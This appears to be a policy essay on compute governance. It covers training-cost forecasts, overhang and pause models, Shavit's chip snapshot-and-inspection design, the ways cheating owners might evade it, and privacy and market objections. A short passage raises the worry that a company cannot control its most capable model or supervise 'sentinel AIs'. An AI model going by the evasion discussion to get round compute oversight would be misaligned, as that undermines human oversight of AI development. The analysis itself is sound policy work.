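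Large-scale inference is harder to detect than large-scale training because chips processing separate queries don't need fast links to each other, so an operator can spread the work over many ordinary data centres. Ord expects this to make data-centre monitoring, identity checks on cloud customers and export controls less effective.

The cost of running a model at a given level of performance is also falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is a 73-fold fall each year, though other ways of averaging the same data give falls from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. At the median rate, a task that cost $3,000 would cost about $41 after one year and less than a dollar after two.

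## Economic models of cheaper training and of delayed computing power

Better methods, cheaper chips and copied models all bring a given capability within reach of more people. Estimating how long governments have before that happens requires combining these trends, which Rob Wiblin pressed Heim to do in June 2023 (Wiblin and Harris). Wiblin accepted that controls on large data centres might work for a few years. But he expected people to be able to train really dangerous models on home computers in about ten years, so he thought compute governance had only "a five- or 10-year era". After that, governments would have to restrict hardware far more heavily, centralise it under constant watch, or accept that the models would spread to everyone.

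### From $100 million to $100,000

Wiblin asked when one person could train GPT-4 for about $100,000. Altman had put the original cost at over $100 million, so the price had to fall by a factor of 1,000, or about ten halvings. Heim assumed that better methods halved the compute needed every year, a rate taken from image recognition, and that price-performance doubled every two years. Together these give one and a half halvings a year:

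log₂(1,000) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 6.6 years

Heim estimated aloud that the wait would be seven to eight years. He thought it would be longer in practice, because new ideas might become harder to find and the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods. Wiblin added that a small business might lack the data, especially if future models learned from video. However, Heim suspected that the $100 million covered all of GPT-4's development and that the final training run had cost perhaps less than half of that. Halving the starting cost would shorten the wait by eight months.

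Wiblin replied that such obstacles matter little when costs fall exponentially. Making the task four times harder adds only 16 months at Heim's rates. He was sure that an individual could train GPT-4 within 15 years, and thought it might take only ten. He also pointed out that an enormous number of organisations could spend $1 million or $10 million. More dangerous models would take longer to become cheap, since GPT-5 and GPT-6 might each cost ten times as much as the model before. The table applies Heim's rates to different budgets and models, using what each model would cost to train at 2023 prices and with 2023 methods.

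| Budget | $100 million model | $1 billion model | $10 billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
| $1 million | 4.4 years | 6.6 years | 8.9 years |
| $100,000 | 6.6 years | 8.9 years | 11.1 years |

Later measurements imply a wait of between five and seven years before GPT-4 could be trained for $100,000. The lower figure uses Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed by language models halves every eight months, and the higher one uses the 13-month halving time that Patel and Han found in small training runs.

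Heim replied that leading models would advance much faster than the models an individual could train. If the compute behind leading models kept doubling every six months, it would grow 10,000-fold in those 6.6 years, and better methods would make each operation 100 times more useful. By the time an individual could train GPT-4, the leading model would have a million times as much effective compute as GPT-4 (compute adjusted for better methods). In 2023, by comparison, the gap between a $100 million budget and a $100,000 one was only a thousandfold.

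A 10,000-fold increase in compute would raise the cost of a single training run 1,000-fold, to $100 billion, because chips would be only ten times cheaper. Heim acknowledged that the trend might not last and claimed only that it would buy "a couple of more years".

### The access and performance effects

Behind Heim's reply was a theory first developed for data. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, asked whether methods that learn from less data would help newcomers catch up with companies that own a lot of it. They treated a system's performance as a function f of the amount of data d, and assumed that more data always helps but eventually helps less. A more efficient method makes d examples worth a larger number, g(d), so performance rises from f(d) to f(g(d)). This has two consequences for everyone who can use the method:

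- The access effect: a smaller amount of data now gives the performance that used to require d, so more people can reach it.
- The performance effect: the same amount of data now gives better performance, so those already ahead improve too.

Newcomers gain abilities that the leaders already had, but do not overtake them. The leaders' remaining advantage can also be worth more than it looks. A system that succeeds at each task with probability p completes p/(1 − p) tasks on average before its first failure, so raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases that average from 99 to 999. In some markets, such as self-driving cars, a product has little value until it reaches a certain level of reliability, and the leader may be the only one to reach it.

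Heim told Wiblin's listeners to read the paper and replace "data" with "compute". He made the substitution formally that November, in a paper with two colleagues. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, wrote the performance that an investment of i dollars can buy as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve the first function and better methods improve the second.

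They give two examples of how fast the combined cost can fall. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. The cost halved about 1.9 times a year in the first example and 1.7 times a year in the second, slightly faster than Heim's rate of 1.5. At those rates, the cost would fall a thousandfold in five to six years.

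Pilz and colleagues then imagine a "Capability X" that appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. A large investor reaches that level first, a medium-sized company later, and an individual last. By then the large investor's newest model is far better. If X is dangerous, the large investor will usually encounter it first, so governments have a reason to watch the biggest spenders closely and to use the time before others reach X to prepare.

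The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption. Leaders' budgets have grown faster than everyone else's, and leaders increasingly keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap between them and others. Publishing or stealing a model's weights closes that gap at once. Leaders also lose their advantage when performance reaches a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute brings almost no benefit on that task.

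The performance effect preserves the leaders' advantage in capability, but it does not preserve the time they have to use it. Suppose the first developer to reach a capability has R times as much effective compute as some follower, and the follower's effective compute doubles g times a year. The follower reaches the same capability

log₂(R) / g

years later. Better methods that everyone can use leave R unchanged and increase g, so the head start gets shorter. Leaders can lengthen it by spending more or keeping their methods secret, both of which increase R. The theory is therefore convincing about who will usually be first, but the length of the head start depends on the same uncertain rates as Wiblin's calculation.

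### Using the head start for defence

Heim hoped that the leading AI developers would be regulated companies whose models could protect everyone from weaker ones. He suggested that a GPT-5 might defend against the many GPT-4s in other people's hands. He also expected most people not to want to cause harm, just as most people who can buy a gun do not commit murder. That expectation does little to reduce the concern if one person could cause a catastrophe.

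A head start helps only if someone uses it for defence. Pilz and colleagues accept that companies may not do this unless governments pay or require them to, and that developers may not notice a dangerous ability until the public already has the model. Some defences would need new legal powers. Software that stops cyberattacks might have to enter sensitive networks and act without waiting for a person, and protecting people from AI-driven manipulation might mean monitoring their private messages. Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" watching the whole internet and found the idea frightening, because people would be too slow to supervise them. A company also could not safely use its most capable model for defence if it could not control that model.

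Better AI may also help attackers more than defenders. According to Tucker and colleagues, the overall effect on misuse depends on whether a field favours attack or defence, how quickly people adopt protective measures, and whose abilities grow faster as training becomes more efficient. Cybersecurity is a relatively hopeful case, since developers can use AI to find and fix flaws before releasing their software. But Wiblin pointed out that an attacker needs only one flaw while defenders have to fix them all, and there may be too few administrators to install the updates. In biology, Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

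The argument that better models can defend against weaker ones is strongest when harm depends on relative ability. A trader with a slightly faster algorithm beats slower rivals, and a filter that is better than the spammers' software keeps most spam out. But a pathogen is just as deadly if the government has a better model than the pathogen's maker. When a danger begins at a fixed level of capability, a head start is useful mainly because it gives time to put other protections in place, such as controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

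Large investors may not be the first to encounter such dangers. The original AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, over a thousand times less than GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues thought that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. They concluded that compute oversight and defensive AI might both be inadequate if models enabled individuals to do great harm. Heim, a leading proponent of compute governance, was one of these colleagues, so he had accepted much of Wiblin's objection by the end of 2023.

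### Limits that store up progress

Some critics thought that limits on training could make AI more dangerous by causing a sudden jump in capabilities later. Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) illustrates this worry, known as "overhang", with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, and developers can use all of the improvement at once when it ends. Society then has little time to adapt, and safety researchers get little experience with intermediate models.

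The size of the jump in compute after a five-year ban depends on how fully developers catch up. If frontier compute would otherwise have doubled every six months and developers return immediately to that trend, the first training run after the ban uses about 1,000 times as much compute as the last one before it. If they resume growth at the old rate from where they stopped, there is no jump, only a five-year delay. The likely result is somewhere in between.

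At Heim's rate, cheaper chips would account for less than a sixfold increase over those five years. Most of the thousandfold increase would have to come from companies buying far more chips. They might do so even during a ban on large training runs, because they would still need chips to serve customers. But chips alone might not be enough, because engineers learn to manage a very large run by first managing a smaller one, and each generation of products attracts money for the next. When Wiblin asked why Alphabet or the US government could not spend $10 billion on a run 100 times larger than GPT-4's, Heim answered that they would need experienced engineers and that other companies had already reserved many of the chips.

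The effect of a limit also depends on how it ends. A sudden repeal could release several years of stored-up progress, whereas a gradually rising ceiling, or permits for developers who pass safety tests, would release it more slowly. Making chips permanently more expensive creates no comparable stockpile. Heninger looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and concluded there were none. This is only weak evidence about AI, since few technologies depend on an input that keeps improving while the law restricts its use.

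Limits on compute might also push researchers towards more efficient methods, as Hwang had warned in 2018. Developers who expect twice as many chips next year have less reason to try a radical change that might save 99 per cent of the compute. If a cap led them to find such a method, and it also worked at large scale, the frontier could jump when the cap ended. Before then, the method would help everyone below the cap. If a cap doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, so that the compute needed halved twice a year instead of once, the wait for a $100,000 GPT-4 would fall from 6.6 years to four.

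A cap on computing power might do little to speed up the search for cheaper training methods, because developers already had strong commercial reasons to look for large savings, and researchers cannot easily switch from building bigger clusters to inventing new algorithms. A cap could even slow the discovery of some methods, because their benefits appear only in large training runs. Nobody had good evidence of how researchers would respond, because no such cap had existed.

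In May 2023, Gloor answered the overhang argument in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance* by distinguishing two phases. During "ramp-up", training runs grow because companies are willing to spend more and because compute becomes more efficient. Once companies are spending as much as they are willing to, growth comes almost entirely from cheaper hardware. Gloor argued that larger runs now can make later progress smoother only if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world profoundly, needs so much compute that it arrives after ramp-up. If it arrives during ramp-up, allowing larger runs now mainly brings it sooner, and there is plenty of room for a sudden jump in spending whether or not those runs are allowed.

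Anyone who opposes limits because of overhang must therefore either be confident that transformative AI is far off or accept more danger if it comes soon in exchange for more safety if it comes later. Gloor thought that such confidence was unwarranted, and that slowing down too late could be irreversible while slowing down too early "might still be fine".

Others wanted to save any slowdown for the period just before dangerous AI, when safety research would be most valuable. Gloor replied that this period might already have begun, and that even a perfect limit on compute could not prolong it indefinitely, because algorithms would keep improving. Gloor also doubted that early AI systems would do much to protect the world from later ones, because AI would probably become good at easily automated work before it could help governments cooperate or solve the hardest problems in AI safety.

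Gloor argued strongly against the claim that limits are bound to backfire, but said less about limits that governments abandon halfway. If a cap lasts three years and then collapses during ramp-up, there are unused chips as well as unspent money. Gloor partly allowed for this by suggesting a limit that moves over time and an expert commission that could authorise larger runs.

### Leads, pauses and the record of 2025 and 2026

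Some of these models can be checked against evidence from 2025 and 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US advantage over China in AI computing power at nine to one. If China's compute doubles every six months and methods improve at the rates discussed above, the formula for the head start gives 11 to 13 months, close to the top of Amodei's range.

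This agreement may be partly luck, because the nine-to-one ratio compares whole countries, not their largest training runs. Copying also shortens the real lag. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing US companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distil and steal. The case for defence has a weakness, because on these figures leaders may be years ahead of an individual with $100,000 but only months ahead of a well-funded rival. If that rival publishes its weights, the individual also has to wait only months.

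Heim's assumption about frontier compute fits OpenAI's models poorly. By the estimates Rahman used, GPT-5 took only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier. Doubling every six months would have meant about 28 times as much. Other companies' models may have grown faster. OpenAI still made large gains in capability, so a leader can stay ahead without the growth in training compute that Heim described.

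One forum user suggested that OpenAI's sharp improvement in pretraining during 2026 was the company catching up. If so, it may be a small example of overhang and would show that developers can catch up quickly after a delay, though this delay was accidental and OpenAI kept doing research throughout.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled a deliberate pause. In Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a laboratory's total compute doubles every six months whether or not it is developing new models. Its capability F improves at the rate

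dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^½

where K is total compute, x is the share used for capability research, and φ(F) represents the help that existing models give to researchers. After a year's pause the laboratory has four times as much compute, so it can do research twice as fast as it could at the same level of capability before. In Gan's scenario, development from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts takes 18 months at full speed. If the laboratory pauses for a year at the start and then returns to its usual share, the equation implies that this takes about 11 months, and the year's pause delays the end by only about five.

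The laboratory can avoid this acceleration by using less of its compute for capability research after the pause. Cutting that share from a half to an eighth would preserve the full year's delay and leave more compute for safety research. A government that wanted the whole benefit of a pause would therefore have to keep limiting capability research after the pause ended.

An international pause becomes harder to maintain for the same reason. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country six months behind needs a year to catch up with a leader that stops, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. After both countries have paused for two years, growth in compute cuts the catch-up time to 5.7 months, so the leader has less time to respond if the follower breaks the agreement. In one example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for just under 19 months, or almost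 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, whereas Plan A proposes a five-year pause.

Gan took the timings from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, rather than estimating them from data. Both models also assume that compute keeps growing at full speed during a pause, so their estimates of the effect's size depend on one of the main points in dispute about overhang.

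The AI Futures Project has also modelled Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, which Amodei announced on 30 November 2026. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company would make up almost all the lost time.

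Limits on research have larger effects in the group's models. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help with AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model and finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that moving compute from capability research to customers and safety work, with a 15 per cent cap, would delay the rapid self-improvement of AI by a year. A threshold that applied only to the largest training runs, like those proposed in 2023, would not cover most of this research.

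## Chip-monitoring designs, precedents and the privacy objection

Any limit on training works only if someone can check that developers obey it. A data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are training a forbidden model, training a permitted one or simulating the climate. Inspectors therefore need information from inside, and collecting it could expose companies' secrets and people's private use of computers. In March 2023 Shavit proposed a system meant to reveal forbidden training runs and almost nothing else. Governments could use it to check companies within their borders or to check rival governments.

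### How Shavit's system would work

1. Register the owners. An international group of governments would keep Shavit's directory of chip owners, perhaps with the help of video cameras on key factory machines. If chips disappeared on the way to a buyer, the last recorded holder would be responsible.
2. Take snapshots. At random moments the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would pause the chip and copy the model weights in its memory. The owner would store the copy. The chip would keep only a hash, a short code calculated from the copy. Nobody can work back from the hash to the weights, but different weights would give a different hash.
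3. Record each training run. The owner would keep a "training transcript" containing the code and settings, the training data in the order of use, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals. The inspector would receive only hashes of these files.
4. Inspect a random sample of chips. An inspector would visit the data centre, or have the chips shipped to a neutral site, to confirm their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
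5. Match snapshots to transcripts. The owner would load the real files onto a neutral group of computers that both sides trusted and that had no connection to the outside world. These computers would rerun short stretches of the training, confirm that they led to the weights in the snapshot, and test whether the run had broken a rule.

Snapshots of a chip's weights have to be taken at random times because an owner who knew when one was due could swap in harmless weights. A large model is spread across many chips, so each snapshot captures only a fragment. But a fragment contains at least millions of numbers, which a different training run would almost never reproduce. Inspectors have to physically examine the chips because an owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's security features, though usually not without damaging it.

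The inspector would see serial numbers, hashes, the condition of the chips and a pass or fail verdict, but not the weights, data or code. The inspector would still learn how many chips each company owned, and might need some details about how the weights had changed during training.

Owners would need a transcript for every run on a sampled chip, including runs far below any limit, because a fragment of weights does not reveal the size of the run that produced it. Shavit wanted to exempt some chips used for teaching and small-scale research, but he had no reliable way to confirm that their owners were not secretly using them for a large run.

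### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a company uses a share b of its chips for a forbidden run. A chip picked at random has a probability of 1 − b of not having taken part, so an inspector who picks s chips will miss the run with probability (1 − b)ˢ. To detect it with probability p, the inspector needs

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − b)

If a training run uses 2 per cent of a company's chips, an inspector who wants a 90 per cent chance of detecting it needs to sample about 114 chips, whether the company has 10,000 chips or a million.

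| Share of chips used in the run | Sample for a 90% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 2% | 114 | 228 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

This version of the formula assumes that every chip in the run holds at least one snapshot. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 5 per cent of the chips would have none after a month. Allowing for this raises the sample from 114 to about 120.

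An owner could try to hide a run by using fewer chips for longer, but the run would then go through more rounds of inspection. If the company in the example used a hundredth as many chips for a hundred times as long, the chance of detection would fall only from 90 to 89.8 per cent. Using more chips for less time would not help either, because the total number of snapshots would stay the same and more chips would contain evidence.

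Several owners could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run. To catch them, inspectors would have to treat all the world's AI chips as one stock and take a much larger sample. Shavit imagined a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its completion would take about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed in 2021.

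The inspection workload grows with the world's computing power and with every cut in the limit, so monitoring could become harder than this estimate suggests. Shavit assumed a world stock of chips equivalent to 30 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that buyers acquired the equivalent of 22 million from 2023 to 2025, mostly in 2025, so the real stock has probably passed his figure. Lowering the limit to 10²⁴ FLOP to keep up with better training methods would require about 2,300 inspectors, eight times as many as the IAEA had. Random inspection therefore suits rules about the newest models much better than rules about a fixed level of danger.

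### What the design left unsolved

Shavit described his proposal as a set of open problems, and the hardest was detecting a false transcript of a training run. Researchers had developed ways to prove that someone had trained a particular model, but others had already found ways to fake these proofs. Shavit needed a stronger method because a cheating owner would know the run's true history and might use more computing power to fake the transcript than for the run itself.

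Owners could make cheating harder by committing to their training data before they knew when the snapshots would come. This does not work for some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its training data during training. This limitation matters more now than in 2023 because developers of reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no dependable way to distinguish this work from training. Until someone found one, governments would have to exempt some chips from the snapshots. The system could then show only that the monitored chips had not taken part in a forbidden run, and anyone attempting such a run would use the exempt chips. Shavit hoped that governments would persuade owners to submit more of their chips over time.

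### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia had already tried to control what buyers did with its chips. When cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards, the company added firmware that detected Ethereum mining and slowed it down. Users eventually bypassed the limit.

In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Heim concluded that security is hard and that "everything eventually gets broken" if someone is willing to pay enough. Governments would spend much more to break a control on AI than cryptocurrency miners had spent to break Nvidia's control on mining. He also thought Nvidia's task had been relatively easy because it knew exactly which calculation to look for, whereas AI training takes many forms and nobody knows what future methods will look like. He complained that policymakers "just always love hardware", and pointed out that Apple had needed years to make the iPhone as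 secure as it is.

The mining limit is strong evidence against relying on chips alone to block forbidden work. If the United States sold China chips with such a block and Chinese engineers removed it, China would have the chips' full computing power and the United States could not take them back. Snapshots combined with inspections are less fragile, because an inspector might find the tampering afterwards. Heim wanted remote checks or site visits for this reason. He was also more interested in chips that let developers prove what they had done than in chips that stopped them from doing it. But Nvidia never inspected its customers' cards, so we can't tell from this episode how often inspectors would catch tampering by a skilled government.

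### Personal computers

Howard claimed that limits on training would require watching private machines, and he cited Shavit's own remark about policing personal computers as support. But that remark was about laws against the misuse of finished models, which people can run on consumer hardware. Howard also argued that every chipmaker would have to build in the monitoring, since anyone with something to hide would buy from a company that did not.

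Heim had addressed the worry about personal machines a few weeks before Howard's essay appeared, when Wiblin asked how people were reacting to proposals for AI regulation. Opponents were sharing pictures of flags showing a GPU and the words "come and take it". Heim said he was talking only about specialised chips in data centres. He was not worried about anyone's single GPU, or even hundreds of them, and his concern began at roughly 5,000. Wiblin suggested calling the policy "supercomputer regulation" to reassure small companies, though Wiblin expected the rules to reach smaller and smaller computers as chips and algorithms improved.

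Heim's answer holds for rules on frontier models, but not for a danger that arises at a fixed level of capability. For such a danger, governments would eventually have to choose between letting some dangerous training go undetected and monitoring private computers. Shavit accepted that some training would go undetected, while Howard thought that a limit people could evade at home would fail. Neither wanted surveillance of homes, so they disagreed mainly about whether partial coverage was worth having.

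Howard preferred to protect whatever an attacker would need to cause harm. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, for example, governments could secure those printers. He conceded this would be a big job, but thought it much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers. Shavit's scheme would not restrict all computers, so the fairer comparison is between securing every dangerous kind of equipment and inspecting data centres.

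### Thierer on surveillance and failed treaties

TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reported that Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, had warned of the "Orwellian" surveillance needed to stop unlicensed developers from training frontier models. Thierer set out his reasons in June 2023 in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He mainly criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had considered worldwide surveillance as a protection against technologies that could destroy civilisation. Thierer asked who would set up, pay for and run such a system, and doubted that the United Nations could persuade every government to let outsiders watch its scientists in real time. He thought researchers would avoid valuable work if they feared losing trade secrets or attracting officials' attention.

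Shavit's proposal was much narrower: it would check a sample of data-centre chips after the fact, without following scientists around. However, Thierer also quoted John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who argued that uranium is hard to obtain and has few uses, whereas computing power has almost endless legitimate uses. This point counts against Shavit's proposal, which had to exempt some chips because they do so many kinds of work.

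Thierer expected governments to ignore or reject limits on AI, as some had done with arms control treaties. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and immediately began a huge secret weapons programme, and South Africa and Iraq also ignored the treaty. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against landmines. In 2023 many governments were paying for more computing power, including Britain's, which had set aside £900 million for a research facility and a supercomputer.

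Shavit relied on nuclear precedents. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, IAEA inspectors check that countries with nuclear power are not making weapons. By Shavit's count, 33 countries had benefited from nuclear power and only nine had nuclear weapons. He also cited the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors make random checks of its missiles in return for assurance that the United States was obeying the same limits.

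The failure of the biological weapons treaty is a weak argument against inspection, because Thierer himself notes that the treaty lacked any real means of enforcement. The landmine treaty shows that powerful states may refuse to take part, a problem no inspection technology can solve. Shavit's examples also have limits. Thierer argued that nobody can tell how much the nuclear treaties achieved and how much the expense of making a bomb did. States that accept intrusive inspections can also withdraw from them when relations break down. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last of the missile treaties, in February 2023, a month before Shavit's paper appeared.

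### Abuse of power

Monitoring could also be dangerous because of who controls it. Strict control of AI chips would require an authority strong enough to overcome companies and perhaps governments, and that authority would hold a resource that much of the economy depends on. Leaders who were already dismantling democratic checks could use it to favour allies, cut off opponents and stay in power. If this made their rule permanent, the harm could be as irreversible as the disasters monitoring was meant to prevent. Thierer quoted another writer's warning that "[g]lobal totalitarianism is its own existential risk". Howard thought that a board deciding who could build the most powerful AI might itself become the most powerful group in the world.

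A government can monitor the uranium in a nuclear power station without monitoring the homes and businesses that use the station's electricity. But AI chips do their users' general-purpose work directly, so a government that wants to know what the chips are doing has to learn something about those users.

Shavit answered that his system would not detect small training runs, which would limit what an authoritarian government could do with it, and that monitoring could make powerful AI companies more accountable to the public. He also called the system "fundamentally non-coercive", because it needs the continuing consent of those it monitors. That is a reasonable description of an agreement between countries, but a company cannot easily refuse its own government. The neutral computers that check training data for malicious code could also check it for banned political writing. Hashes protect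 a developer's files from the inspector, but they do not limit which rules a government enforces.

Wiblin called the civil liberties issues "super-important" but said they needed a separate conversation, after people had understood how the mechanisms might work. Heim agreed, and accepted that some of the mechanisms could enable a surveillance state to some degree. Yet in the same discussion they considered placing large numbers of chips with a few trusted organisations. Heim mentioned a "compute bank", a set of internationally managed data centres, though he did not endorse it. Postponing the question of abuse was understandable in an interview, but it is a more serious omission from a policy, because designers decide while building the system who can read the records and who can switch off the chips.

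### Trade secrets and cloud customers

Shavit proposed using hashes and neutral computers to address the worry about trade secrets. The neutral facility would have no permanent storage, and either a trusted third party or both sides together would run it. He noted that the US Census Bureau already operates secure centres where researchers can use sensitive data. But an AI facility would be a more attractive target because it would briefly hold models that may have cost billions of dollars to develop. Rival governments would also have to agree that its hardware had no backdoors. Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need for trust, but they were far too slow for large models.

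Cloud companies have a different problem, because the work on their chips belongs to their customers. Heim pointed out that Netflix stores and runs its service on Amazon's computers, although Amazon has a competing video service. Netflix can do this because encryption keeps Amazon from seeing its data. Requiring cloud companies to inspect customers' work would undermine customers' trust and could drive away even those doing legitimate work.

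In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud companies check who their customers are, much as banks do. The US government would set a computing-power threshold high enough to exempt most customers, and would adjust it over time. Above the threshold, companies would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim wanted the government to design the scheme with the industry and to seek similar rules abroad.

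These checks are much less intrusive than Shavit's snapshots. Heim thought that even knowing only what each customer rents "gets you a long way", but this information does not show whether the customer is training a dangerous model or a harmless one. A customer could also stay below the threshold by renting from several companies, unless someone combined the companies' records. If officials lowered the threshold as training became cheaper, they would collect information about many more people. Egan and Heim reasonably presented the scheme as a complement to other rules.

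Heim also wanted the police to have a direct line to cloud companies, so that they could quickly shut down a model causing harm, such as one running a disinformation campaign. Acting that quickly would leave little time for a court to decide whether the material is disinformation.

### Designs and disputes since 2023

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking large-scale AI work, based on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. Three are security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Each could provide evidence of a violation on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat several.

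Inspectors could attach some of the external devices to chips already in use, which addresses one of the weaknesses Shavit had admitted. But Baker and colleagues found that, until engineers made substantial progress, a determined state could probably get round both the external devices and the chip features. Many of these had not yet been built or thoroughly tested. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though it is hard to know how well they would work if employees were loyal or frightened. After two years of further research, Shavit's method had more backups but was still not ready to use.

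Baker and colleagues gave the danger of abuse more weight than it received in the 2023 interview. They warned that monitoring without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They wanted to limit monitoring to operations that use thousands of AI chips for months, and to require several parties to approve any enforcement action taken through the monitoring equipment. Shared approval would make it harder for one government to misuse an international system, but it would do less to protect people from a government that monitors its own companies and controls all the approving parties.

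Even the simplest form of tracking, a location check, has caused disputes, though it reveals far less than a record of what the chip has computed. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to be able to confirm their location. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, citing American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors and publicly opposed building in tracking or remote off switches, which it said hackers could exploit. If China objects to a location check that only the United States controls, a joint system would need hardware that both countries could examine. Shavit had suggested publishing the designs of chips' security components for this purpose.

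In 2026, critics again raised the charge of dystopia, this time against Plan A, the proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. They called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that registering and inspecting chip factories, large buyers and data centres is ordinary regulation. He compared it with the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which are a nuisance for doctors and sometimes cause shortages but have not produced a police state. He guessed that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the middle of the range for regulatory burden to the 95th percentile, though an expert he consulted put the starting point at the 20th.

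Alexander also argued that people already accept similar or worse intrusions. Banks monitor payments, and OpenAI staff review some customers' conversations for signs of violence. The US rules of January 2026 require chipmakers to certify who their customers are, how those customers check their own customers, and how well they guard the chips. Alexander saw no sign that the people who condemned Plan A had objected to any of this.

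The comparison with medicines is less reassuring than he suggests. Pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so those rules do create records about individuals. Plan A would also eventually let either the American or the Chinese government halt the chips in a data centre at any time, whereas drug regulators have no such power over medicines already in people's homes. Adding surveillance can also do harm even where other surveillance already exists.

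Alexander is more persuasive about what could happen without regulation. He expects that one company, or the government that takes it over, could end up with most of the power from AI. Plan A is meant to prevent this by spreading computing power and research among 10 to 15 companies in several countries. But he concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as its ban on new models with published weights, and leave out the parts that spread it.

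## Market evidence and the objection that incumbents would gain

Alexander feared that without regulation one company might end up with most of the power from AI. In 2023 many critics of compute governance expected regulation to have a similar effect. A few companies already controlled most of the computing power for large training runs, so the critics thought rules about such runs would make those companies the government's main source of expertise. If the rules also required a licence, newcomers could not compete without one, and the law would protect a lead that cheaper technology might otherwise have ended.

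### Who held the computing power in 2023

In September 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, published Vipra and West's *Computational Power and AI*, which found one or a few dominant firms at almost every stage of the supply chain. TSMC took roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the revenue from the most advanced chipmaking and was the only company able to make Nvidia's H100. A new chip factory cost about $7 billion in 2017 and more than $20 billion by 2023. In cloud computing, Amazon had 32 per cent of the market, Microsoft 23 and Google 10. Nvidia's software, CUDA, strengthened its lead in chips because developers knew it well and would find it hard to switch.

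Chips were also scarce. Altman told Congress that OpenAI was so short of them that it would prefer fewer people to use its product. Laboratories got computing power through agreements with cloud companies, several of which also bought shares in the laboratories.

| AI company | Cloud company | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $10 billion investment; Microsoft is the exclusive cloud provider |
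| Anthropic | Google | $300 million for a 10 per cent stake; Google is a preferred provider |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Minority stake worth up to $4 billion |
| Cohere | Google | Google is the preferred provider |
| Hugging Face | Amazon | Revenue-sharing partnership |

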